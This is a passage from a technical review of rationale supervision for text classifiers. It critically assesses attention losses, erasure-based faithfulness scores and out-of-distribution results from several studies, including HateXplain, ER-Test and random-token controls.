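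A method could still be too insensitive to detect a real change. This is a serious concern for input times gradient, whose rankings for two unsupervised models with different seeds had a tau of only 0.22. But in the model with the rollout constraint, input times gradient rose by 17 points and DecompX to the label by 18, so both can detect a large change. Neither detected a change from attention supervision, which makes a large change unlikely but leaves a small one possible. Herrewijnen and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since SHAP missed a change that was visible in their models' behaviour.

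Every comparison here also uses only the order of the scores. Suppose the attributions for "a truly superb film" change from (0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.20) to (0.01, 0.40, 0.58, 0.01). The share on the marked words "truly" and "superb" rises from 60% to 98%, but the AUC is 1 both times. So a model could come to depend much more on the words that already had the highest scores without any change in AUC or tau. Measuring that dependence requires changing the words and observing the prediction.

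## What deleting tokens shows

Papers on rationale supervision often use two erasure tests from DeYoung and colleagues, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, as evidence that supervised explanations are faithful.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to the class it predicts for the full text $x$, and let $h$ be the tokens that its explanation highlights. The first score removes these tokens and the second keeps only them:

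$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus h), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(h)$$

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, but here lower is always better. Both scores can be negative.

The classifier that decides from the final punctuation mark might give "I hate this movie?" a 0.95 probability of being negative. If the probability is 0.94 without "hate" and 0.52 for "hate" alone, highlighting "hate" has a comprehensiveness of 0.01 and a sufficiency of 0.43, both bad. If it is 0.50 without the question mark and 0.93 for the question mark alone, highlighting the question mark has a comprehensiveness of 0.45 and a sufficiency of 0.02.

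An attribution method ranks all the tokens, so researchers must choose how many count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues either take as many as people mark on average in that dataset, or average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They also score random highlights for comparison. For a BERT-based model on film reviews, the average comprehensiveness was 0.058 for random highlights, 0.129 for attention and 0.187 for LIME, a method that deletes many random sets of tokens and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. On e-SNLI, attention was only slightly more comprehensive than random highlights (0.105 against 0.081) and had worse sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487). LIME did better on both measures, as one might expect, since it also works by deleting tokens.

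### HateXplain's attention loss

Mathew and colleagues, who introduced *HateXplain*, trained BERT and a recurrent network with and without a cross-entropy loss on attention, which they weighted by 100. They dropped the 919 posts on which all three annotators chose different labels, trained on 80% of the rest and tested on 10%. For the deletion scores, they highlighted the top five tokens in each post, about the average length of a human rationale.

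The loss raised BERT's accuracy from 69.0% to 69.8% and the recurrent network's from 62.1% to 62.9%. The table shows the other scores without and with the loss. Plausibility is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking. For a random ranking, it roughly equals the share of tokens that people marked.

| Network | Source of highlights | Plausibility (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
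|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Attention | 0.778 → 0.626 | 0.447 → 0.424 | 0.057 → 0.160 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.747 → 0.722 | 0.436 → 0.500 | 0.008 → 0.004 |
| Recurrent | Attention | 0.643 → 0.841 | 0.278 → 0.281 | 0.001 → 0.039 |
| Recurrent | LIME | 0.650 → 0.685 | 0.308 → 0.343 | −0.075 → −0.075 |

Mathew and colleagues say that supervision improved BERT's faithfulness scores when LIME chose the highlights. Their results support this, although the gain in sufficiency is tiny and they don't report the spread across training runs. But the loss was applied to attention, and the highlights chosen by attention became less faithful by both measures. They also became less plausible, which is odd because the loss should at least have moved attention towards the human marks, as it did in the recurrent network. The paper doesn't explain this.

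With LIME attributions for BERT, comprehensiveness rose while plausibility fell slightly, so the prediction came to depend more on the five most influential tokens, but these tokens were no closer to the ones people had marked. Higher comprehensiveness therefore does not necessarily mean a shift towards human reasons.

### Supervised Rational Attention

Eilertsen and colleagues call their method Supervised Rational Attention. It applies a squared-error loss to one attention head in layer 8 of BERT and uses that head's attention as the explanation. On HateXplain, the loss raised accuracy from 68.4% to 69.5%. The F1 score for individual highlighted tokens rose from 0.122 to 0.648, and the share of highlighted tokens that people also marked rose from 27% to 94%.

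These gains look larger than they are because a single unsupervised head is a weak starting point. In Mathew and colleagues' experiments, ordinary BERT attention already had a token F1 of 0.497 and an AUPRC of 0.778, slightly above the AUPRC of 0.753 that Eilertsen and colleagues report with supervision. Their method trains the chosen head to highlight the right words, but judged by AUPRC, a ranking measure, the result is no more plausible than ordinary BERT attention.

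They also claim that the explanations are more faithful. The evidence for this is a comprehensiveness of 0.417 and a sufficiency of −0.013, averaged over five runs. They give neither score for their own model without the loss, although they trained one, so the effect of supervision on faithfulness is unknown. They compare their results with published ones instead:

| BERT model, with attention as the explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
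|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT (Mathew and colleagues) | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT with attention loss (Mathew and colleagues) | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT first trained to predict masked rationale labels | 0.479 | 0.067 |
| Supervised Rational Attention | 0.417 | −0.013 |

The method has the best sufficiency of the four but the worst comprehensiveness. Its comprehensiveness is only 0.03 below ordinary BERT's, with a standard deviation of 0.019 between runs, so the gap doesn't show that supervision made the explanations less faithful. But the claim that they became more faithful depends entirely on sufficiency.

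For Brazilian Portuguese comments, Eilertsen and colleagues compare their method with LIME and SHAP explanations of unsupervised models. With BERTimbau, comprehensiveness was 0.454 for supervised attention, 0.909 for LIME and 0.846 for SHAP. Sufficiency was again slightly better with supervised attention (−0.036 against 0.024 and 0.022). The comparison changes both the training and the explanation method, so it can't isolate the effect of either. Still, the comprehensiveness scores count against their suggestion that attention may reflect the decision better than explanations computed afterwards.

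### Training on the marked words alone

In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco avoid supervising any explanation. They worry that a loss on an explanation teaches the model to adjust the explanation, so they run the classifier on the marked words by themselves and reward a high score for the correct class:

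$$L = w_1 L_{\text{task}} + w_2 L_{\text{rat}}, \qquad L_{\text{rat}} = -\ln\frac{\exp g(r)}{\exp g(r) + \sum_{j}\exp g(c_j)}$$

Here $g$ is the model's score for the correct class before the softmax, $r$ is the human rationale, and each $c_j$ is a random sample of tokens from the same text. The loss is low when the rationale supports the label much more strongly than the random samples do. The main experiments used two random samples per text and trained only the classification layer.

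For each dataset and model, an algorithm produced a range of classifiers with different weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the researchers chose by hand one that seemed a good compromise. The table shows how this classifier differs from one trained only on labels. The explanations come from LIME, and the simple linear classifier uses weighted word counts.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (points) | AUPRC (points) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
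|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, hateful or normal | DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| HateXplain, hateful or normal | BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | −0.05 | −0.40 |
| HateXplain, hateful or normal | Linear | −9.35 | +6.96 | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews | BERT-Mini | +0.28 | +0.39 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Film reviews | Linear | +0.56 | +0.85 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
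| Tweets, positive or negative | DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Tweets, positive or negative | BERT-Mini | +0.37 | +0.64 | +0.01 | −0.06 |
| Tweets, positive or negative | Linear | +0.24 | +0.40 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

For DistilBERT on HateXplain, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 84.0% and AUPRC rose from about 81 to 82. On film reviews, DistilBERT's AUPRC rose only from about 11 to 12, and a random ranking would score about 8. The researchers chose the classifiers using test results, which probably inflates these small gains.

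Training did not use LIME, so the rise in its AUPRC is better evidence that the model changed than a rise for an attribution used in training would be. But the apparent size of the change depends on the attribution method. For the larger version of BERT on HateXplain, AUPRC rose by 2.5 points with LIME and by 8.8 with SHAP.

Resck and colleagues conclude that their method preserves faithfulness. This is roughly right for comprehensiveness, which fell in six of the nine cases but usually by 0.05 or less. The improvement in sufficiency is harder to interpret because the classifier was trained on thousands of fragments made up of marked words. In eight of the nine chosen classifiers, the loss on these fragments had more than half the total weight. A classifier trained this way should be more confident when it sees a few important words on their own, whether or not the explanation describes its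 decisions on full texts any better.

They also reran BERT with the HateXplain attention loss and compared it with their own method on all three classes. Their method had an AUPRC of 73.0 against 72.0 and a sufficiency of −0.14 against −0.12, but a comprehensiveness of only 0.40 against 0.53. They say their method improves plausibility and preserves faithfulness, which is hard to reconcile with its lower comprehensiveness.

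### What else can change the scores

A classifier trained on complete texts can't be relied on to give sensible probabilities for fragments like "I this movie?" and "hate", so a fall in probability may come partly from the damage to the text. The sufficiency score also depends on what the missing context contributed, which is the problem Kamp and colleagues raised.

Carton and colleagues computed these scores with human rationales as the explanations, using six datasets and four kinds of model, none trained on an explanation loss. With RoBERTa, a more accurate relative of BERT, comprehensiveness was between about 0.3 and 0.5. In five of the six datasets, human rationales had worse sufficiency with RoBERTa than with logistic regression or a random forest, which were usually much less accurate.

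Some low scores occur because the rationale is incomplete. In a Wikipedia comment with two insults, an annotator marked only one, and deleting it changed the prediction by just 0.001 because the other insult remained. The model can also cause a low score. For the e-SNLI pair about the man on the couch, keeping only "sits" and "laying" lowered the probability by 0.998, although a person needs those two words to see the contradiction.

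The model's default answer matters too. Carton and colleagues' model for detecting personal attacks predicted "no attack" even for an empty text. An empty rationale for a harmless comment therefore had nearly perfect sufficiency and zero comprehensiveness. To correct for this, they divide the change in probability by the change that comes from deleting the whole text:

$$\text{normalised comprehensiveness} = \frac{p(x) - p(x \setminus h)}{p(x) - p(\varnothing)}$$

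If deleting the highlights lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.75, comprehensiveness is 0.20. The normalised score is 0.80 if the probability for an empty text is 0.70, but only 0.22 if it is 0.05. An explanation loss could change the default answer or the model's general confidence, so raw scores from models trained with and without the loss may not be comparable. The scores also kept changing during training, sometimes by a lot, after RoBERTa's accuracy had levelled off. Differences of a few hundredths between two models, like several of those above, could therefore be due to when training stopped.

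Carton and colleagues also trained and tested RoBERTa on rationales alone. On four of the six datasets, this model was more accurate than one trained on full texts and tested on rationales, most clearly on e-SNLI. So human rationales had seemed insufficient partly because the model had not been trained on fragments. Lower probabilities also don't always mean wrong answers. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, keeping only the rationale lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.15 on average but made the model more accurate.

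Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that the scores can rise a great deal with no change to the explanations. (Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.) They trained a second BERT to recognise whether an input is a complete text, a set of highlights, or a text with its highlights removed, and which label the highlights are for. The combined program sends complete texts to the original classifier. It gives the matching label a probability of 1 when the input is only the highlights, and 0 when the highlights have been removed.

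| Highlights on film reviews | Comprehensiveness, original classifier | Comprehensiveness with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random tokens | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The F1 score on complete reviews stayed at 92.4. With the detector, random highlights scored higher on comprehensiveness than any real explanation of the original classifier.

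Rationale supervision doesn't add such a detector, so this doesn't suggest that published scores are fraudulent. But both scores measure behaviour on inputs that ordinary training leaves unconstrained. An extra loss can change that behaviour by accident, and training on inputs that contain only the marked words changes it directly.

Hsia and colleagues discuss two remedies from earlier work. The first is to retrain the model on texts without the highlighted words, but this tests a different model from the one that needed explaining. The second is to include randomly masked copies of the texts in the original training, so that incomplete texts are familiar to the model. The second seems more useful for comparing models with and without supervision, provided that both are trained on the same masked copies.

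### Reliance on the human-marked words

Even a perfect score for a model's own highlights would not test the reliance account, which is about the words people marked.

Suppose deleting "hate" lowers the predicted probability by 0.40 in both an unsupervised and a supervised model, and deleting "movie" lowers it by 0.05 in both. If the unsupervised model's attention highlights "movie" and the supervised model's attention highlights "hate", comprehensiveness rises from 0.05 to 0.40. The supervised explanation is more faithful, but the two models rely on "hate" equally.

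To measure the change in reliance, one has to delete the human rationale $r$ from both models' inputs and then, as a control, delete an equal number of unmarked tokens $c$ instead. With $p$ now standing for the probability of the correct label, so that both models face the same question, the extra effect of deleting the rationale is

$$E = \left[p(x) - p(x \setminus r)\right] - \left[p(x) - p(x \setminus c)\right] = p(x \setminus c) - p(x \setminus r)$$

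Supervision has increased reliance on the marked words, compared with other words, if $E$ is larger in the supervised model. An invented example shows why the control is necessary:

| Model | Full text | Without rationale | Without control tokens | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Supervised | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

Deleting the rationale produces a drop of 0.58 in the supervised model and 0.40 in the unsupervised one. But the control deletion also produces a drop that is 0.18 larger in the supervised model, so that model has just become more fragile. Ideally, the control tokens should resemble the rationale tokens, since random tokens will often be words like "the". Averaging over several random choices of control tokens would reduce the noise.

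No one appears to have published this full comparison for text classifiers trained on human rationales. Carton and colleagues deleted human rationales, but only from the inputs of unsupervised models. Ghaeini and colleagues came closest, with the deletion test of their gradient penalty. The table gives the share of positive examples that each network detected before and after the deletion:

| Dataset | Without penalty | With penalty | Fall without penalty (points) | Fall with penalty (points) |
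|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE (events) | 77.5% → 52.2% | 76.1% → 45.0% | 25.3 | 31.1 |
| ERE (events) | 86.6% → 73.2% | 87.3% → 70.6% | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| Children's books, missing names | 76.3% → 30.2% | 74.5% → 28.5% | 46.1 | 46.0 |
| Children's books, missing nouns | 39.0% → 16.6% | 38.9% → 15.4% | 22.4 | 23.5 |

The paper reports the falls as percentages of the starting values, which makes the penalised network look more sensitive on all four datasets. In percentage points, the difference is clear only for events. The two tasks based on children's books may also be poor tests, because the deleted word is the answer the network has to find, and any good network should stop detecting the answer once it is gone.

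The event results are consistent with the reliance account. But there was no control deletion, so the penalised networks may have become more sensitive to missing words in general. The marks were also simulated and the penalty was very weak, so the results may not apply to an attention loss on BERT.

Even the full comparison could miss a model's reliance on the marked words when a text repeats its evidence. Carton and colleagues removed random parts of human rationales and found a lot of redundancy in those for film reviews, SST and personal attacks. If a review calls a film "superb" in one sentence and "a triumph" in another, and the annotator marked only the first, deleting "superb" may barely change the prediction even if the model uses both. Rationales meant to be complete, such as those for SST, would make a better test. Ferreira and colleagues found that supervising attention on SST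 barely changed independent attributions, and running this comparison on the same models would take only a few extra predictions per sentence.

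## Performance on unfamiliar data

The strongest evidence for the reliance account comes from tests on unfamiliar data, where shortcuts learned in training can stop working. Deletion tests and independent attributions provide little support for it.

### Inference models trained with 25 seeds

Stacey and colleagues ran the most careful experiment of this kind. They trained BERT on about 550,000 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, with and without a loss on three top-layer attention heads, and used 25 random seeds for each version. They then tested the models on SNLI, the dataset to which e-SNLI adds explanations, and on several harder or less familiar collections:

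- **SNLI-hard** contains the SNLI test pairs that a model shown only the hypothesis got wrong.
- **MNLI** has sentence pairs from many kinds of writing. Its matched and mismatched sets differ in which kinds they cover, but both are unfamiliar to a model trained on SNLI.
- **HANS** contains pairs on which simple rules about shared words and syntax fail. "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", for instance, use the same words, but neither entails the other.
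- **ANLI** contains pairs that people wrote to be difficult for models, often with several sentences in the premise.

The last column of the table gives the accuracy gain as a share of the unsupervised model's errors.

| Test set | Accuracy without supervision | Accuracy with supervision | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77% | 90.17% | +0.40 | 3.9% |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36% | 80.15% | +0.79 | 3.8% |
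| MNLI, matched | 72.28% | 73.19% | +0.91 | 3.3% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 72.52% | 73.36% | +0.84 | 3.1% |
| HANS | 56.83% | 58.42% | +1.59 | 3.7% |
| ANLI | 31.81% | 31.41% | −0.40 | −0.6% |

The gains on SNLI, SNLI-hard and MNLI are small but very unlikely to be due to chance. The gain on HANS is significant by itself but not after correcting for testing on seven datasets. On ANLI, both models did slightly worse than random guessing among the three labels, so that test can't show much about supervision.

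Stacey and colleagues emphasise that the gain was larger on the harder data. But there are more errors to correct on a harder test set, and supervision removed a similar share of them on every set except ANLI. If supervision had mainly reduced BERT's reliance on the hypothesis alone, it should have removed a larger share of errors on SNLI-hard than on SNLI as a whole. The results look more like a slight general improvement than a special benefit on unfamiliar data.

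Not all improvements carry over to other datasets, so one that does is still worth having. Stacey and colleagues also tested a much larger system that generates an explanation for each possible label and uses these explanations to make its prediction. It gained 1.02 points on SNLI but only 0.03 on SNLI-hard, and lost 0.85 on MNLI. They also adapted an earlier attention loss that supervises the average of all the heads. That loss gained 0.22 points on SNLI and 0.87 on MNLI, which suggests some extra benefit on unfamiliar data.

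The benefit may be smaller for stronger models. With DeBERTa, accuracy on SNLI rose from 92.59% to 92.69%, which removed about 1.3% of the errors. Stacey and colleagues report no out-of-distribution scores for DeBERTa.

### From the hypothesis to the premise

Supervision may have helped by shifting BERT's attention toward the premise. The premise and the separator after it received 22.9% of the top layer's attention from CLS without attention supervision, and 50.9% with all 12 heads supervised. The premise's share also rose in the layer below, even though the loss didn't apply there directly.

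This shift is consistent with the gain on SNLI-hard, where guessing from the hypothesis alone gives the wrong label, so a model that uses the premise more should do better.

Attention to the premise is a poor measure of how much a model uses it. SNLI-hard contains only pairs that the hypothesis-only model gets wrong, yet the unsupervised BERT got 79% of them right. BERT must already have been using the premise for most of these pairs, despite giving it less than a quarter of its top-layer attention. Information about the premise could have reached CLS through the vectors at the hypothesis words.

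Attending to the right words does not always lead a model to the right answer. In one of Stacey and colleagues' examples, the premise mentions a "grin" and the hypothesis says someone is "happy". The supervised model attended to both words, which a person would use to see that the premise implies the hypothesis, but it wrongly answered "neutral", as the unsupervised model did. In another example, the supervised model attended to "person" in the premise and "child" in the hypothesis and correctly answered "neutral", while the unsupervised model answered "contradiction".

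A more direct test would replace each premise with an unrelated one and check whether the supervised model's answer changes more often. Stacey and colleagues didn't run this test, but they found that shuffling the attention targets lowered accuracy, so the gain seems to depend on which words the model is trained to attend to.

### Sentiment and inference in ER-Test

Joshi and colleagues compared many more versions of rationale supervision, but ran each with only three seeds. Their framework, ER-Test, has three kinds of test. Unseen-dataset tests use other datasets for the same task. Contrast-set tests edit existing examples slightly to alter their meaning, such as turning "big dog" into "small dog". Functional tests use examples built from templates to check one ability at a time, such as handling negation or ignoring typos.

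BigBird was trained on SST for sentiment analysis and e-SNLI for natural language inference. The loss compared human rationales with one of three types of attribution: top-layer attention, input times gradient, or scores from UNIREX, a method that trains a model to produce attributions. Six losses were tested with each type: squared error, absolute error, Huber loss, binary cross-entropy, KL divergence and the order loss.

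Two of the six losses, squared error and Huber loss, differ only by a factor of two in these experiments. Huber loss equals half the squared error for errors below a threshold and grows more slowly above it. Joshi and colleagues set the threshold to 1. Attribution scores and human marks both lie between 0 and 1, so errors never exceed the threshold, and replacing squared error with Huber loss has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. Yet with UNIREX, accuracy on Yelp was 82.3% with squared error and 89.9% with Huber loss. Either the results are very sensitive to $\lambda$ or three seeds are too few to compare losses.

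The table shows some of the best and worst of the 18 combinations, with standard deviations across seeds. The sentiment scores are accuracies and the inference scores are macro F1.

| Attribution and loss | SST (familiar) | Amazon | Yelp | Film reviews | e-SNLI (familiar) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 94.2 ± 0.8 | 90.7 ± 1.4 | 92.1 ± 2.7 | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 76.2 ± 1.3 | 46.2 ± 4.4 |
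| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 ± 0.9 | 92.2 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.2 | 96.2 ± 2.0 | 76.9 ± 0.9 | 50.3 ± 3.1 |
| Input times gradient, absolute error | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 92.0 ± 0.3 | 94.6 ± 0.3 | 95.5 ± 1.3 | 78.8 ± 1.0 | 52.4 ± 4.5 |
| Input times gradient, order loss | 94.4 ± 0.1 | 89.5 ± 2.7 | 88.0 ± 6.4 | 84.5 ± 10.2 | 79.1 ± 0.9 | 55.3 ± 3.6 |
| UNIREX, binary cross-entropy | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 86.4 ± 3.6 | 83.6 ± 6.4 | 74.7 ± 14.5 | 69.1 ± 1.6 | 40.9 ± 1.2 |

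Joshi and colleagues found no significant gain on familiar data but large gains on unfamiliar data. Attention supervision was the most consistent, improving the average on all four unfamiliar datasets with every loss. These results are weaker evidence than 24 independent improvements would be, because all the comparisons on a dataset use the same three unsupervised runs. If those runs happened to go badly, every supervised model would look good by comparison.

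One weak run probably inflated the gain from attention supervision on the film reviews. The unsupervised models averaged 89.8% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Three runs scoring 82%, 93.5% and 94% would produce those figures, and without the weakest of them the gain would be 2.4 points instead of 6.3. Ferreira and colleagues used the same pretrained model with 15 seeds and found a gain of 2.1 points in F1.

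Joshi and colleagues call many of the out-of-distribution gains significant, using a one-sided Welch's t-test with a threshold of 0.05. Running that test on the averages and spreads in the table gives a p-value of about 0.12 for attention with absolute error on film reviews, which is above the threshold, and about 0.03 for the best result on MNLI. The MNLI result was the highest of 18 combinations, so some of the gain may be luck.

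Another problem with the MNLI results is that the unsupervised model did badly. Its F1 was 46.2, whereas Stacey and colleagues' unsupervised BERT had an accuracy of about 72%. The different measures are unlikely to explain such a gap. The model was also weak on familiar data, with an F1 of 76.2 on e-SNLI, compared with 89.4 for the unsupervised BERT that Kamp and colleagues trained. Even the best supervised model in ER-Test is far below an ordinary BERT on MNLI. Rationales may have partly made up for poor training, so they might not help a well-trained model as much.

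The order loss on input times gradient gave the best result on MNLI but did worse than no supervision on all three unfamiliar sentiment datasets. UNIREX also often did worse than no supervision. Joshi and colleagues suggest that this is because they didn't train UNIREX's scores to be faithful, in order to save computation. The loss could then make the scores resemble human rationales without tying them closely to the classifier's decision.

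### Word lists

For sentiment, a list of words worked about as well as human marks on individual texts. Joshi and colleagues combined two sentiment dictionaries into a list of about 170,000 words and phrases, and treated every listed word in a training text as important. With absolute error on input times gradient, the list gave 95.8% accuracy on film reviews and 94.1% on Yelp, compared with 95.5% and 94.6% for the SST rationales.

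The similar scores fit Joshi and colleagues' argument that general sentiment words carry over to new data, but they could also mean that the exact choice of words matters little.

A word list worked less well for hate speech, where it named the words that should not matter. The losses treated group names as unimportant and every other word as important. With input times gradient, most of the losses increased bias against these groups. Bias was measured by how far the false positive rate for each group's name differed from the overall rate. Only the order loss reduced it on every dataset. The order loss also raised accuracy from 89.4% to 92.8% on posts from Gab, which the models had not trained on. Requiring every word except the group names to be important constrains a model much more than Kennedy and colleagues' penalty, which applied only to the group names.

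### What a better score can show about reliance

The gains on unseen datasets could also come from less overfitting or from fewer training runs that perform poorly. These tests can't separate the possible causes, because the new texts differ from the training data in length, vocabulary and many other ways.

Contrast sets provide better evidence because only a few words change. If a review calls a film "gripping" and the edited version calls it "tedious", a model that ignores this word will give both versions the same label and get one of them wrong. Contrast consistency is the share of examples for which the model gets the original and all of its edited versions right.

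On edited IMDb reviews, consistency rose from 73.9% without rationales to 81.3% when rationales supervised the model's attention using absolute error. Each review has one edited version with the opposite label, so a model that gets only one of the two right has given both the same label. Based on the accuracies on the original and edited reviews, this happened for 25.7% of the pairs without supervision and 18.3% with it.

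This is some of the best evidence for the reliance account, because the supervised models responded more often to words that determine the label. But it comes from only three seeds, and consistency for the unsupervised models varied by 4.6 points. Also, a model that classifies reviews better for any reason will tend to get more pairs right.

The results were different on the contrast sets for inference. With the order loss on input times gradient, accuracy on the edited pairs rose from 43.7% to 52.8%, but consistency, which measures how often the model gets both the original and its edited versions right, fell slightly from 16.8% to 16.2%. Attention supervision reached a slightly higher consistency of up to 19.3%.

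The functional tests cover vocabulary, robustness to small edits, logic, and names or numbers. Supervising input times gradient usually reduced the average failure rate, and the order loss did best, although it had done worse than no supervision on unfamiliar reviews. Supervising attention had mixed results, and UNIREX did worse than no supervision. On a sentiment test that turns a negative statement into a positive one, models failed 59.7% of the time without rationales and 37.5% of the time when trained with an absolute error loss on input times gradient. On inference tests whose template negated the premise, models failed more than 90% of the time with or without supervision.

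The average failure rate is hard to interpret because Joshi and colleagues rescale each test before averaging. A test on which every model fails about 1% of the time can then affect the average as much as one on which the models' failure rates differ by 20 points.

### Argument detection on new topics

Kamp and colleagues' experiment on detecting arguments is the closest thing to a recent replication on unfamiliar data, apart from Ferreira and colleagues' work on sentiment. The task is to decide whether a sentence makes an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. The dataset already marked which words belong to the argument, and Kamp and colleagues used these as rationales for a loss on last-layer attention. One split of the data uses the same topics for training and testing, and the other uses different topics for each.

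The table gives each model's F1 without rationales and the ratio of its F1 with rationales to its F1 without them. Pythia and GPT-Neo are decoders, and ModernBERT is a newer encoder. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | F1 without rationales, same topics | F1 without rationales, new topics | Ratio, same topics | Ratio, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.808 | 0.692 | 1.01 | 1.14 (1.10 to 1.18) |
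| Pythia | 0.741 | 0.712 | 0.93 | 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05) |
| ModernBERT | 0.733 | 0.702 | 1.01 | 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02) |
| GPT-Neo | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.99 | 0.97 (0.91 to 1.01) |

BERT's F1 on new topics rose from 0.69 to about 0.79, which nearly closed the gap with familiar topics. This improvement is far larger than any that Stacey and colleagues found. None of the other models improved on new topics.

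Without supervision, BERT's score fell by 0.12 when the topics changed, while the other models' scores fell by 0.03 or less. BERT may have learned to recognise words about particular topics, and the rationales may have directed it to words that signal an argument on any topic. The other models had less of this problem to correct. This explanation fits the reliance account and Herrewijnen and colleagues' finding that human rationales have an advantage over random tokens when the data contain a strong shortcut.

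Kamp and colleagues used three seeds and mostly default settings. They also didn't train a version on random tokens, so the loss may have helped BERT by reducing overfitting to the training topics, regardless of which words the loss favoured.

They also trained on e-SNLI but tested only on familiar data, where the ratios were between 0.98 and 1.00. A gain as small as Stacey and colleagues' would round to 1.00, so these ratios neither confirm nor contradict their result. No one appears to have repeated their tests on SNLI-hard, MNLI and HANS with newer models and a similar number of seeds.

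## Whether human rationales do better than random tokens

To find out how much of a gain comes from the words that people marked, researchers can train another model with the same loss but with random tokens as the target. Its score $S_{\text{random}}$ splits the gain into two parts:

$$S_{\text{human}} - S_{\text{none}} = (S_{\text{random}} - S_{\text{none}}) + (S_{\text{human}} - S_{\text{random}})$$

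The gain from supervision combines the effect of having the loss with what the human marks add. In the visual question answering experiments of Shrestha and colleagues, nearly all of the gain came from having the loss.

Random annotations don't always work as well as human ones. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combined a loss on the explanation with losses on the model's predictions. One of these requires the right answer when only the important image regions remain, and another requires an uncertain answer when only the unimportant ones remain. On one dataset, the method raised accuracy on unfamiliar data by up to 4.7 points, and random annotations did not reproduce the method's improvement.

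### Random tokens on ordinary text

Herrewijnen and colleagues ran the control on text with BERT and DeBERTa. The tasks were sentiment (Zaidan and colleagues' film reviews and SST), hate speech (HateXplain) and stance, or whether a comment is for or against a topic such as home schooling. They trained on 100, 200 or 500 texts and on each full dataset, using five attention losses: mean squared error, mean absolute error, KL divergence, order loss and attention mass. They averaged each result over three seeds.

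If a text has $r$ marked tokens, the random control selects $r$ unmarked ones where possible. For "a truly superb film", the softmax target is (0.13, 0.37, 0.37, 0.13) with the human marks and (0.37, 0.13, 0.13, 0.37) with the random ones. In SST, where rationales cover about 10 of 22 tokens, the random target is nearly the opposite of the human one. This is a harsher control than a truly random choice, because it directs attention away from the words people consider important.

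The table gives BERT's macro F1, averaged over the five losses, after training on film reviews. The unfamiliar data are Yelp reviews, product reviews and two sets of difficult sentences.

| Training reviews | Familiar, no loss | Familiar, human | Familiar, random | Unfamiliar, no loss | Unfamiliar, human | Unfamiliar, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
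| 200 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 1,472 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

When BERT was trained on 200 or 500 reviews, the attention loss helped a great deal, but random tokens gave nearly all of the benefit that human rationales did. With the full dataset, neither made much difference. Human rationales had a small lead on familiar data at every training size, but the test set has only 189 reviews, so a lead of 0.02 is about four reviews.

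The other tasks provide little further evidence. After training on all 14,102 hate speech posts, BERT's average F1 on three unfamiliar datasets was 0.60 without an attention loss, 0.62 with human rationales and 0.61 with random tokens. For stance, the corresponding averages on unfamiliar data were 0.39, 0.40 and 0.41. Guessing between two equally common labels would score about 0.50, so the stance models had learned almost nothing that carried over to unfamiliar data.

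The DeBERTa results are hard to use because the tables probably contain errors. For SST and stance, many of the scores on unfamiliar data are identical for human and random targets, down to the standard deviations, although the same models' scores differ on familiar data. BERT's familiar-data results for HateXplain also repeat those for SST exactly.

### Does the loss slow overfitting?

Herrewijnen and colleagues tested whether the attention loss slows overfitting by training both models on shuffled labels, which a model can fit only by memorising them. Without an attention loss, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. With the loss, neither model converged, and the curves looked much alike whether the loss used tokens from human rationales or random tokens.

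This is good evidence that the loss hinders memorisation whichever tokens the target marks, but weaker evidence that hindering memorisation caused the gains on real labels. With batches of 16 and five epochs, 500 reviews make 160 training steps, but 200 reviews make only 65 and 100 reviews only 35. Training on the two smallest sets therefore ended before BERT started to overfit the shuffled labels. The comparison is rough, since the learning rate and the labels both affect how fast a model fits.

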